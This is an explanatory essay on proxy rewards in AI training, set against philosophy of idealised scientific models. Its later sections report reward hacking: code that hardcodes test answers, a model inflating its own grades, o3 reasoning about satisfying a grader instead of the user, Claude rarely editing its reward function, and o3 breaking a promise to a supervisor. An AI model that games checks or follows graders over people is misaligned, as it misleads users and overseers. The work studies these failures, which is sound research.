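# Simplified but partly false proxies as training targets for AI systems

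## Training targets, proxies and true objectives

A training target is the reward, label or score that training pushes an AI system to match or increase. The developers of a chatbot may want honest and useful answers, but no computer can measure honesty and usefulness from text. So they train on something a computer can calculate, such as a prediction of which answer people would prefer, or the share of tests that a piece of code passes. The *true objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the true objective, and in some cases the two differ. Some proxies are wrong by mistake, while others are deliberately simplified, much as physicists treat gas molecules as points that never attract one another.

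### What a reward does to a model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains models with rewards. Suppose a language model is asked at what temperature water boils on top of Mount Everest, and it can answer only "about 70 °C", which is right, "100 °C", which is wrong, or "I don't know". The model has a score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities, which start at 20, 50 and 30 per cent. A grader gives a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know".

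The average reward, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.35. Policy gradient, the usual method for training language models on rewards, subtracts this average from each answer's reward to get the answer's *advantage*, which is +0.65 for the right answer, −0.35 for the wrong one and +0.15 for "I don't know". *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the simplest case, where the model can adjust each answer separately, an answer's score moves in proportion to its probability times its advantage. One step of size 1 takes the three probabilities to about 24, 44 and 33 per cent. This raises the average reward to 0.40, so every answer's advantage is lower at the next step. Once the average passes 0.5, the advantage of "I don't know" becomes negative and its score begins to fall too.

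In real training, the computer estimates the averages from a sample of outputs. Because a neural network uses the same parameters for all its outputs, changing the probability of one output also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Even in the small case, only differences between rewards affect training, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. An answer that the model almost never gives also has almost no effect on training, however high its reward.

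*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat, which can illustrate the general vocabulary. The *state* is the situation the system faces, in this case the room's temperature. An *action* is something the system can do, such as switching the heater on or off. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "on whenever the room is below 70 °F". The *reward* is a number the system receives after each action, say 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70 and 0 if it isn't. Training starts with a policy that switches the heater on or off at random and adjusts it over many trials to collect more reward.

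Because actions have later consequences, the agent's goal is to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over time. Designers often *discount* future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and an endless stream of 1s adds up to 10 instead of infinity. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. A state such as sitting in a dentist's chair can therefore have a low reward but a high value, because it is unpleasant now but prevents pain later.

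The reinforcement learning setup is usually simpler for a chatbot. The prompt is the state, the whole reply is a single action, and the model receives one reward at the end. Lambert notes that implementations usually leave out discounting.

All this assumes that a goal can be expressed as a running total of numbers. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption explicitly as the reward hypothesis, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proved when it holds. The paper treats a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the ranking if and only if the ranking obeys five axioms. Four come from classical utility theory, including the requirements that preferences never run in a circle and that any two prospects can be compared. Someone who thinks justice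 and mercy can't be compared violates the second of these requirements. The fifth axiom governs how much a preference between two futures shrinks when the same step precedes both, which determines the discount. The result also applies to the usual situation in AI, where a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent does the learning. Most research on proxies sets aside the question of whether the axioms hold and writes the true objective as a reward function that nobody can see.

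### Where rewards come from

Designers write some rewards by hand. A chess program gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the system earns 1 for each time step that the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on its track. Rules like these take very little computation, and anyone can read them and notice what they omit. They suit tasks in which sensors or a rulebook can determine success, but nobody has such a formula for good advice.

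For goals that people recognise but can't define, developers learn the reward from human comparisons. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model*, typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, is then trained to score replies so that the scores predict the picks. Scores are usually converted to probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 as 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores. A reply that scores one point higher has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 per cent chance. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback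 (RLHF). For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose methods were later used for ChatGPT, Lambert gives 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

When a program can check a model's output, developers use it to set the reward. In the set-up that *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, each word fragment the model writes is an action. Every action but the last gets zero reward, and a verifier gives a reward of 1 at the end if and only if the final answer is correct. The undiscounted return is then the model's success rate. For code, the checker is commonly a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the expected results on chosen inputs. Shang and colleagues count these "verifiable" rewards among the imperfect proxies, because mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps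 and sometimes misread the answer, and no set of unit tests covers every input. Developers also combine sources of reward, as in the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which used checkers for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

### The gap between proxy and objective

If the boiling water example instead had a grader who couldn't check the fact and rewarded a confident tone, both temperatures would earn 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0. The model, the starting point and the update rule would stay the same.

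| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | After one step | Reward for confidence | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About 70 °C" (right) | 20% | 1 | 23.7% | 1 | 20.5% |
| "100 °C" (wrong) | 50% | 0 | 43.7% | 1 | 56.0% |
| "I don't know" | 30% | 0.5 | 32.6% | 0 | 23.5% |

The average proxy reward rises from 0.70 to 0.77 while the average true reward falls from 0.35 to 0.32. The right and wrong answers receive the same proxy reward, but nearly all the gain goes to the wrong answer because the model was already more likely to give it.

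*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines the *proxy gap* for an output as its true reward minus its proxy reward. It reserves the term *misspecification* for a proxy that fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of outputs. The distinction is sensible because a gap of the same size for every output does no harm. But a proxy that preserves the ranking can still change what a model learns. If the proxy lowers the reward for "I don't know" from its true value of 0.5 to 0.05, the three answers keep their ranking, but "I don't know" falls below the model's average reward, so training makes it less likely instead of more likely. The effect of a false reward depends on the model being trained as well as on how far the reward is from the true one.

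### Four ways a proxy can be false

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, separates three forms of proxy, and work on reward learning supplies a fourth.

A proxy can omit features that matter. A step counter measures only one of the many things that affect health, and a department that counts publications ignores whether the papers are original. Neth calls this a subset proxy and attributes it to people counting only what they can measure. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards, describes a similar problem in which the proxy covers only part of the relevant area. For example, a city that finds it too costly to monitor speeds on every road may monitor only the highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets.

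A proxy can also include every relevant feature but weight them too simply. Suppose accuracy matters three times as much as style in a summary, but nobody knows the ratio, so the proxy just adds the two scores. Under the true weighting, a draft with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for style beats one with 0.6 and 0.8, by 3.0 to 2.6. The plain sum ranks the second draft higher, by 1.4 to 1.2. Human preference data can contain the same fault. Lambert attributes sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, partly to data that give too much weight to being supportive or confident and too little to being accurate.

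Another kind of proxy tracks something that tends to accompany the goal but is different from it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes such a reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of an output, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to favour, and α is the weight on q. Even when α is large, the reward can rank a worse output above a better one. With α at 0.8, an output with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 scores 0.74, while a worse one with q = 0.7 and s = 1 scores 0.76. The paper constructs a case in which RLHF lowers the true rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

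Finally, a proxy can reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case an assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

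Their formal example shows that a small confusion can do a lot of damage. An agent moves from a waiting state with reward 0 to a stepping stone with reward −1, then to a goal with a large reward, and then back to waiting. Leaving the waiting state takes a long time on average. If the goal's reward is 100 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1 in 100 per step, a full round lasts about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 a step. Now suppose the proxy gives the stepping stone a reward of 5, which is reasonable because it leads to the goal. Under the proxy, an agent that stays on the stepping stone forever earns 5 a step, while one that keeps making the rounds earns about 1.03. The true average reward for staying there is −1 a step, the lowest of any policy in this example.

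Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this environment, any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value leads to that outcome if the goal is rewarding enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only their three-state environment. They expect similar trouble wherever the truly rewarding states are hard to revisit and the promising but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in. Many tasks don't have these features.

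### Deliberate and accidental falsity

Designers often add smaller rewards for steps toward a goal to speed up learning, because a beginner rewarded only at the goal has nothing to learn from until it gets there by luck. These rewards falsely treat the steps as valuable in themselves. The same falsehood can also enter by accident. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they judge partly by where each seems to be heading, but the standard fitting procedure assumes that they judge only what the clip contains. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons between single steps, the procedure returns the value of each state instead of its reward.

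A deliberate simplification is a departure from the truth that the designer knows about and accepts for some benefit, such as speed, low cost or the ability to measure anything at all. The philosopher Catherine Elgin uses the term *felicitous falsehood* for a more ambitious case, a representation whose inaccuracy helps its users see a real feature of its subject. An accidental error is a departure that the designer doesn't know about and so can't plan for. The update rule handles deliberate simplifications and accidental errors the same way, because it takes in only a number.

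*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) documents a reward that was both simplified by design and wrong by accident. OpenAI offered ChatGPT users a "Nerdy" personality and trained it with a reward for playful, nerdy style. The reward also unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. During training, creature words also increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward never applied. OpenAI suspects a loop in which later training reused the model's own outputs containing these words as examples. It removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone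 found the cause.

The general worry about training on proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Developers still often build useful systems on proxies, including some that are false by design, so the law can't be literally true of every proxy. When does a partly false target teach a system the true pattern behind it, and when does it teach the falsehood?

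## How false models help scientists see real patterns

Physicists who treat gas molecules as points can work out the pressure in a real cylinder, and biologists study evolution in imaginary populations of infinite size. Nobody believes these assumptions, yet scientists learn true things by making them. They keep making them even when more accurate models are available. In *True Enough* (2017), Elgin argues that philosophers should change their theory of knowledge to fit this practice. Under a theory that allows only truths, such models can only be temporary aids, but scientists expect the models that replace them to be better and still not strictly true.

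*Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) defines Elgin's idea of a felicitous falsehood more exactly. The misrepresentation is deliberate, and the insight it gives must come from the inaccuracy itself rather than from luck. Leaving things out isn't enough to make a model false in this sense, since every description does that. Elgin's examples distort what they represent. Diagrams usually stretch the Earth's nearly circular orbit into an obvious oval so that students can see that it is an ellipse. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell filled the electromagnetic field with imaginary vortices and "idle wheels" so that he could apply what he knew about machinery to electricity.

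Elgin thinks that calling all of these models approximations explains little, because the word covers too many different things. Snell's law of refraction is accurate only for materials with the same optical properties in every direction, and most materials aren't like that. A model of perfectly rational car buyers describes no actual buyer, but it works because individual quirks cancel out across the market. These models succeed for different reasons, which still need to be explained.

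### Exemplification

Elgin's explanation starts from samples. A paint card in a shop has a certain colour and refers to that colour, because customers know the card is there to show it. She calls this combination of having a property and referring to it *exemplification*. The card also has a weight, a shape and a distance from the Eiffel Tower, but it exemplifies none of them.

A useful sample makes a property easy to observe without distractions. Elgin (2011) notes in *Making Manifest* that the radiation in some nuclear reactors is a brilliant blue, but a paint company would be foolish to send customers to a reactor to choose a colour. They couldn't easily get in, and the surroundings would distract them. The company instead makes a small, stable card with nothing on it to draw attention away from the colour. Scientists also prepare samples to isolate the property they want to show. A chemist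 who wants to show how well water conducts electricity distils it first, because in rainwater the current might come from the impurities.

Elgin argues that a false model can be informative because an exemplar displays only some of its features, so it can differ from its subject in all the others without misleading anyone who knows how to read it. The comparison with paint is weak in one respect. Unlike a paint card, an ideal gas doesn't exist, so it is less clear how it can have properties to display.

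### Denotation, demonstration and interpretation

Elgin adapts three steps from the philosopher R. I. G. Hughes to describe how scientists get from a false model to a true conclusion. Suppose an engineer wants to know what will happen when a piston squeezes the gas in a cylinder to half its volume.

*Denotation* means using the model to stand for the thing, as a name stands for a person. The engineer uses an imaginary gas made of bouncing points to stand for the gas in the cylinder.

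*Demonstration* is reasoning inside the model by its own rules. *Veritism refuted?* (Nawar, 2019) outlines this reasoning for a gas. A point of mass m moves back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. Its momentum changes by 2mv each time it hits one wall, and it returns to that wall every 2L/v seconds, so it exerts an average force of mv²/L. Dividing this force by the area of the wall gives the point's contribution to the pressure, mv²/V, where V is the volume of the container. Because the points don't interact, their contributions add up. If the temperature and therefore the average speed stay the same, halving V doubles the pressure. The general result is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, where p is the pressure, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant.

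*Interpretation* means applying the model's result to the real system. The engineer concludes that the pressure in the cylinder will roughly double, but not that the gas molecules have no size. She treats the real gas as what Elgin calls an ideal gas "with distortions", and then ignores the distortions.

Demonstration needs limits because valid inferences never run out. For example, it follows from pV = nRT that the thing in the cylinder is not a giraffe, and that the law holds in New York. Elgin argues that a model comes with permissions and prohibitions as well as equations, so knowing how to use it includes knowing when to stop drawing conclusions from it. In a model of a dripping tap, physicists may treat the water as a vertical line only where the drop is about to break off, not along the whole stream, because there the water is much longer than it is wide.

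### What the ideal gas law leaves out

Physicists have an equation that puts the forces between molecules back in. The virial equation is

pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

where N is the number of molecules and k is Boltzmann's constant. Nk is equal to nR, so the ideal gas law is what remains if every term after the 1 is zero. B represents the forces between pairs of molecules and C those among triplets, as Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) explain in *Idealizations and Understanding*, and adding terms makes the equation as precise as anyone likes.

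For carbon dioxide at room temperature, B is about −120 cubic centimetres per mole. At atmospheric pressure, a mole of the gas fills about 24,500 cubic centimetres, so B/V is −0.005 and the forces between pairs of molecules lower the pressure by half a per cent. The ideal gas law is excellent under these conditions. It becomes a poor approximation when the mole is compressed to 600 cubic centimetres, where B/V is −0.2 and those forces lower the pressure by a fifth.

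The false assumption reveals a pattern that dilute gases share. B, C and D differ from gas to gas and change with temperature, so carbon dioxide and helium seem to obey different laws when those terms are included. Without them, one relation between pressure, volume and temperature covers both gases. When the simple law gives the right answer, its users also learn that the forces between molecules are too weak to matter there.

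### Infinite populations

Some models in genetics assume an infinite population, which isn't even close to true of any real one. In any finite population, the frequency of a gene variant changes a little each generation just because some animals happen to have more offspring than others, a process called genetic drift.

In a hypothetical herd of 5,000 animals, 60 per cent of the 10,000 copies of a gene are variant A and the rest are variant a. Chance alone will typically move A's share up or down by about half a percentage point in one generation. If natural selection favours A, so that each copy leaves 2 per cent more descendants than each copy of a, that also raises A's share by about half a point. A biologist with records of a single generation couldn't tell whether selection or chance had caused the rise.

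In an infinite population, luck averages out completely. The ratio of A to a then grows by exactly 2 per cent a generation, which takes A from 60 to 90 per cent in about 90 generations. A real herd of 5,000 would typically finish within two or three points of that, because selection keeps pushing in the same direction while the pushes from chance partly cancel. The model is false about the herd's size and about drift, but it reveals the steady trend that drift obscures. The Hardy–Weinberg model, the standard starting point in population genetics, removes selection too, so the percentages never change. Biologists use it as a baseline for measuring everything that does change them.

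### Permission to simplify, or a duty

Many philosophers would accept that scientists *may* ignore details of this kind. Elgin makes the stronger claim that they *ought* to, because too much information hides patterns. Solving the full equations of fluid flow for one dripping tap, including gravity, the shape of the nozzle and everything else, would give the right shape for the drop. But the solution wouldn't show that gravity is irrelevant at the breaking point, or that other liquids break in the same shape. Elgin makes a similar argument about the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. They apply to foxes and rabbits, to starfish and molluscs, and, she suggests, to predatory lenders and their borrowers. A detailed account of how each species breeds would explain each case separately and hide their similarity.

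She also borrows a rule of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that people expect speakers to give no more information than the listener needs. A student given the whole virial equation for a problem where only the first term, 1, matters will wonder what the other terms are for.

Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, defends idealised models on more modest grounds. Real gas molecules aren't spheres, but calling them spheres does no harm because their true shapes make no difference to Boyle's law, which states that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. Setting a factor to zero can also vividly mark it as irrelevant. The blog post *Idealisations in Economics*, drawing on Strevens, explains that a factor may affect a quantity's exact value and still be irrelevant in this sense, as long as it makes no difference to why the value falls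 roughly where it does. Elgin agrees with much of this but thinks it explains only why the falsehoods are permissible, not why scientists are better off with them.

Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, gives a different reason why idealizations are valuable. The world is causally complicated and human minds are limited, so people need simple patterns to understand and control anything, and scientists find those patterns by "lying a little bit" about the rest. Unlike Strevens and Elgin, she allows false assumptions about factors that make a difference. Drift alters the final figure in the herd of 5,000, but a biologist studying selection may still assume it away, as long as it hasn't swamped selection.

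Elgin replies that talk of human limits makes models sound like crutches. People need calculus to work out rates of change, but nobody considers it a crutch or expects a finished physics to do without it. The analogy is fair, but it doesn't refute Potochnik. A mind with unlimited attention could solve the full equations for every liquid, compare the solutions and notice the common shape without needing the simplified model, though the pattern would be just as real. For people with limited attention, Elgin and Potochnik give nearly the same advice.

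### Does the falsehood itself deserve the credit?

Several critics accept that idealised models help but deny that their false parts add anything to understanding. Sullivan and Khalifa grant that a false assumption is convenient because it makes calculations easier and important features more noticeable, but they show that a more accurate model delivers the same knowledge with more work. For example, the virial equation adds the terms B/V, C/V² and so on to the ideal gas law to account for forces between molecules. In a thin gas, the volume V is large, so these terms shrink towards zero, which leaves the ideal gas law and shows that the forces don't matter there. Sullivan and Khalifa also argue that the simple model deserves trust only where it agrees with the accurate one. If the extra terms hadn't shrunk, relying on the ideal gas law would have led scientists to wrongly dismiss the forces.

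Sullivan and Khalifa reject the obvious reply that noticing the right things is part of understanding. They argue that illusions and prejudices are noticeable too, so being noticeable has no value in itself. It is also not enough for a falsehood to cause someone to believe a truth. They imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by picturing the gas particles as a community that has banished Einstein. The picture leads them to a truth, but it would be odd to call it a contribution to physics.

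Le Bihan (2019), in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, similarly reads Elgin's own theory as saying that falsehoods help to display the partial truths in a model, and that the model's value for knowledge rests on those truths. Nawar argues that philosophers who put truth at the centre of knowledge can accept Elgin's examples without changing their view. They can say that pV is *approximately* equal to nRT, which is true. They can treat the equation as a limiting law that becomes exact as the pressure approaches zero, as chemistry textbooks often do. They can also distinguish believing a claim from accepting it as a working premise, and object only to believing falsehoods. Someone who knows that the ideal gas law is an idealisation understands more than someone who takes it as exact, and the extra thing they know is true. On Grice's rule, Nawar points out that a teacher can write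 down the whole virial equation and add that the later terms don't matter for today's lesson.

One can also deny that the models are false, on the ground that they should not be read literally. Two towns may lie 4 centimetres apart on a map, but competent readers use the scale to convert that distance into 40 kilometres. A biologist who writes "infinite population" may likewise mean one large enough for drift to be negligible. Elgin's account allows for this view, since she holds that the stretched diagram of the Earth's orbit is correct if readers take it to show only that the orbit is an ellipse. The drawback is that the model is then true only when combined with a key for interpreting it, which scientists seldom write down.

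The replies on Elgin's side are strongest where the true and false parts are hard to separate. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models can't be split into an accurate part that accounts for their success and a distorted part that doesn't matter. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, offer liquid helium as an example. If physicists assume that it is a gas whose particles never interact, which is plainly false of a liquid, they can calculate that it should enter a new state at 3.3 degrees above absolute zero. In experiments, helium does become a superfluid, at 2.17 degrees. Doyle and colleagues add that a more realistic set of assumptions doesn't yield this prediction. Khalifa, who co-wrote the paper, has since abandoned its premise that easier calculation and salience have value for knowledge.

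Potochnik returned to the dispute in *Abandoning Veritism*, observing that scientists keep using the ideal gas law despite having more realistic treatments, and that ecologists keep explaining cooperation with game theory despite having more accurate models of inheritance. If truth were their only aim, they should add detail. But convenience would explain these habits equally well, and she concedes that a determined defender of truth as the only aim can maintain that position.

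Sullivan and Khalifa have the better argument about the gas law, because the accurate derivation exists and gives the same result. Helium is a harder case for them. But the simple model's predicted temperature was off by about half, and physicists needed the experiment to learn which part of the prediction to keep, so any credit the false model deserves is shared with the experiment.

### Three conditions for a useful falsehood

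The two sides disagree about why false models work, but their examples point to the same three conditions for using one safely. An experiment that Elgin describes illustrates all three. To find out whether bisphenol-A, a chemical used in plastics, causes cancer in mammals, researchers take genetically identical mice, keep them in identical surroundings and give half of them massive doses. Wild mice don't live in these conditions, and people are exposed to far smaller amounts of the chemical.

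**The model must share the relevant pattern with its subject.** The mouse experiment bears on human health only if the chemical affects mice much as it affects people, and if a large dose over a short time has effects like those of a small dose over a long time. Researchers need outside evidence for both assumptions. They also need outside evidence to apply the economist Thomas Schelling's model to real segregation. In that model, agents on a checkerboard move whenever fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours are of their own type, and the board ends up segregated although no agent demands a majority. Sullivan and Khalifa observe that if racist institutions and prejudice had caused all real segregation, the model would have identified no actual cause of it. They cite surveys of residents' preferences as evidence that the model does identify one.

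**Its errors must not matter for the purpose at hand.** Laboratory mice have no predators, which doesn't matter in a study of cancer but would invalidate a study of survival in the wild. An economist can treat car buyers as perfectly rational to explain total sales, but a psychologist studying why teenage boys like flashy cars can't, because that assumption leaves out the behavior being studied. Potochnik makes the same point about models that assume infinite populations, which are suitable for studying selection but not drift. If the aim is to cover every important influence, whether an infinite model is adequate depends on the actual population. In a herd of 50, chance typically moves the percentage of A by about five points a generation, ten times as much as selection does, so a forecast from the infinite model would be nearly worthless.

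**The user of a false model must know which inferences to draw from it and when to stop using it.** Suppose the exposed mice also grew fatter. Elgin notes that researchers who knew of no link between obesity and cancer would rightly set this aside, but would have reason to look again if someone later discovered one. Only their background knowledge would have changed. Similarly, a student who took the stretched diagram of the Earth's orbit at face value would expect the distance to the Sun to vary enormously over the year. Scientists mostly acquire this kind of knowledge through training and practice, and they can't get it from the model itself, just as they can't tell from pV = nRT at what pressure to stop using the equation.

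## Using a proxy and exploiting it

If a false model of a gas can teach a physicist something true, a false reward might do the same for an AI system. The case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The simplified target contains a real pattern.
2. Training passes that pattern to the learner.
3. The learner doesn't acquire the falsehood as well.
4. Therefore the simplified target is useful.

### Does the target contain a real pattern?

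Unit tests are usually a good proxy for whether a program works. Most programs that pass a sensible set of tests also work on other inputs, as long as they were written to solve the problem. But a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers also passes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls this compression, meaning that a simple evaluator gives one score to many different behaviours, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same reward.

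Training a model on a proxy changes the model's outputs, whereas describing a gas with an equation doesn't change the gas. As the outputs change, the proxy can stop tracking the real goal. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 38 solve the problem and pass the tests and 2 pass by hardcoding the answers. A pass then indicates a correct program 95 per cent of the time. But both kinds of program earn the same reward, and hardcoding also works on problems that the model can't solve. If training raises the number of hardcoded programs to 57 while the number of correct ones stays at 38, a pass indicates a correct program only 40 per cent of the time, even though the tests haven't changed.

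A proxy is especially unreliable when the model controls the measurement. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to summarise text and used the model's own grades as its reward. The reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. When the model graded itself but its grades didn't affect the reward, it was overconfident, but training didn't inflate the grades.

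A target can also lack the pattern from the start. For *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) deliberately built such a target from 103 coding problems with wrong test cases. A correct program fails these tests, but a model can pass them by hardcoding the expected outputs or ending the program before any test runs.

### What does training pass on?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that a trained model almost never satisfies its training objective, even if the objective is exactly what the designer wants. Textbooks, by contrast, commonly describe reinforcement learning as producing agents whose goal is to maximise reward. The paper divides the shortfall into three errors. Approximation error arises because a network of finite size can't represent the best policy exactly, optimisation error because training stops before it finds the network's best settings,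 and estimation error because the training data are only a sample of the situations the system will meet.

Estimation error matters most here because it changes what the system learns. If two features always occur together in training, a reward for one is also a reward for the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. The reward was accurate, so a truer target doesn't guarantee that the system will learn the correct pattern.

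In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that a reward strengthens the processing that led to it, rather than giving the system a description of the good to adopt. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is processing the trash, the can and the movements of its arm, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later work out that pressing the button updates its network, but its training hasn't made it want the button pressed. Turner adds that a robot that cares about tidying would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

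If Turner is right, the comparison with science needs adjusting. Unlike the ideal gas law, which is a false statement, a reward states nothing, so it is false only when someone reads it as a measure of what the designer wants. A designer could choose a reward because it builds useful habits, even if it would be absurd as a statement of the goal. Designers already do this when they reward steps towards a goal. But rewards build bad habits in the same way. If hardcoding earns the reward, training strengthens the processing that led to hardcoding, whatever the tests were for.

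### Who knows when to stop?

The premise that the learner doesn't acquire the falsehood is the hardest to defend. The engineer with the gas cylinder avoided acquiring it through interpretation, the last of the three steps that Elgin adapts from Hughes. Policy gradient has no interpretation step, because it takes in only a number.

A physicist can use the virial equation to calculate where the ideal gas law becomes unreliable, but nobody has such an equation for good advice. Maier and colleagues argue that developers therefore can't predict when further training on a proxy will start to do harm, and that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. The need for a general limit doesn't follow from this alone, because developers can still watch for harm by checking samples of outputs more carefully as training goes on.

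This suggests one reply to the objection, which is that the designer can interpret the proxy, as users of the ideal gas law interpret that law. A designer can choose the training tasks, read samples of the outputs, fix a faulty test and stop the training run. In a method called inverse reward design, the learning system itself treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a definitive statement of it.

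Training on a partly false proxy works as long as the designer can see how the false part affects the model. OpenAI eventually traced its chatbot's references to goblins to a reward, but exploits are harder to catch when they look like success. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

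The learner might also help interpret the proxy. A robot that starts from random settings has only the reward to guide it, but a language model has already learned from a great deal of text about programming, including what tests are for, before reinforcement learning begins. It could treat a set of tests as a competent programmer does, as a rough check on whether the code does what it should.

Models may well understand what their designers intend without acting on it. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a version of OpenAI's o3 model was asked for an odd number but also saw a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. In its written reasoning, the model explicitly chose to satisfy the grader instead of the user. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, but in their evaluations of this tendency, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about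 graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts. A pretrained model's knowledge of its designer's intentions can help, but the model also knows about graders and may try to satisfy them instead.

### Reward as a goal

Turner's 2022 essay denied that systems trained by reinforcement learning would come to care mainly about reward. An obvious objection is that researchers compare training methods and keep those whose models score highest, so the whole process selects for high reward even if each update only strengthens habits. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures that aim to pass on as many genes as possible. He also points out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. For example, if the goal in every training level is the only red object, agents that seek red objects score as well as agents that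 seek reward.

This reply is weaker for today's language models than for an agent in a single game. When a model trains on many tasks, the grader's approval is one of the few features that accompany reward in all of them. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues expect further training to favour attention to graders. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that a broad set of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, but noted that it would reinforce doing the tasks just as strongly.

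When language models began cheating on coding tests, some readers took this as proof that Turner was wrong. He answered that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. *Specification gaming* means finding an unintended solution that scores well, such as hardcoding the answers to unit tests. *Reward optimisation* means pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. His essay was about reward optimisation, and he argues that the cheating observed in language models is almost entirely specification gaming. He cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards editing its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

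The models in that experiment are now old, and Turner considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a system would have to start seeking reward early in training, before it had a concept of reward. That argument fails for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. Some of that text says that clever AIs always try to get reward, and a model that regards itself as a clever AI may behave that way. Turner also thinks a developer could easily produce a reward optimiser on purpose, perhaps just by telling a model to prioritise reward.

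He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously. He has said that a model would prove him wrong if it chose extra reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time when it could have only one of them, did so in varied situations, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, has since tested more directly whether models follow reward. A model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to help its user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of Python code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If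 both copies write code in the style their grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the users'.

Before using the method on o3, they tested it on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They then applied it to four versions of o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another, its choices changed comparatively little.

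The team also tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then giving it a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The table shows the share of runs in which the model used the tool.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
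| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

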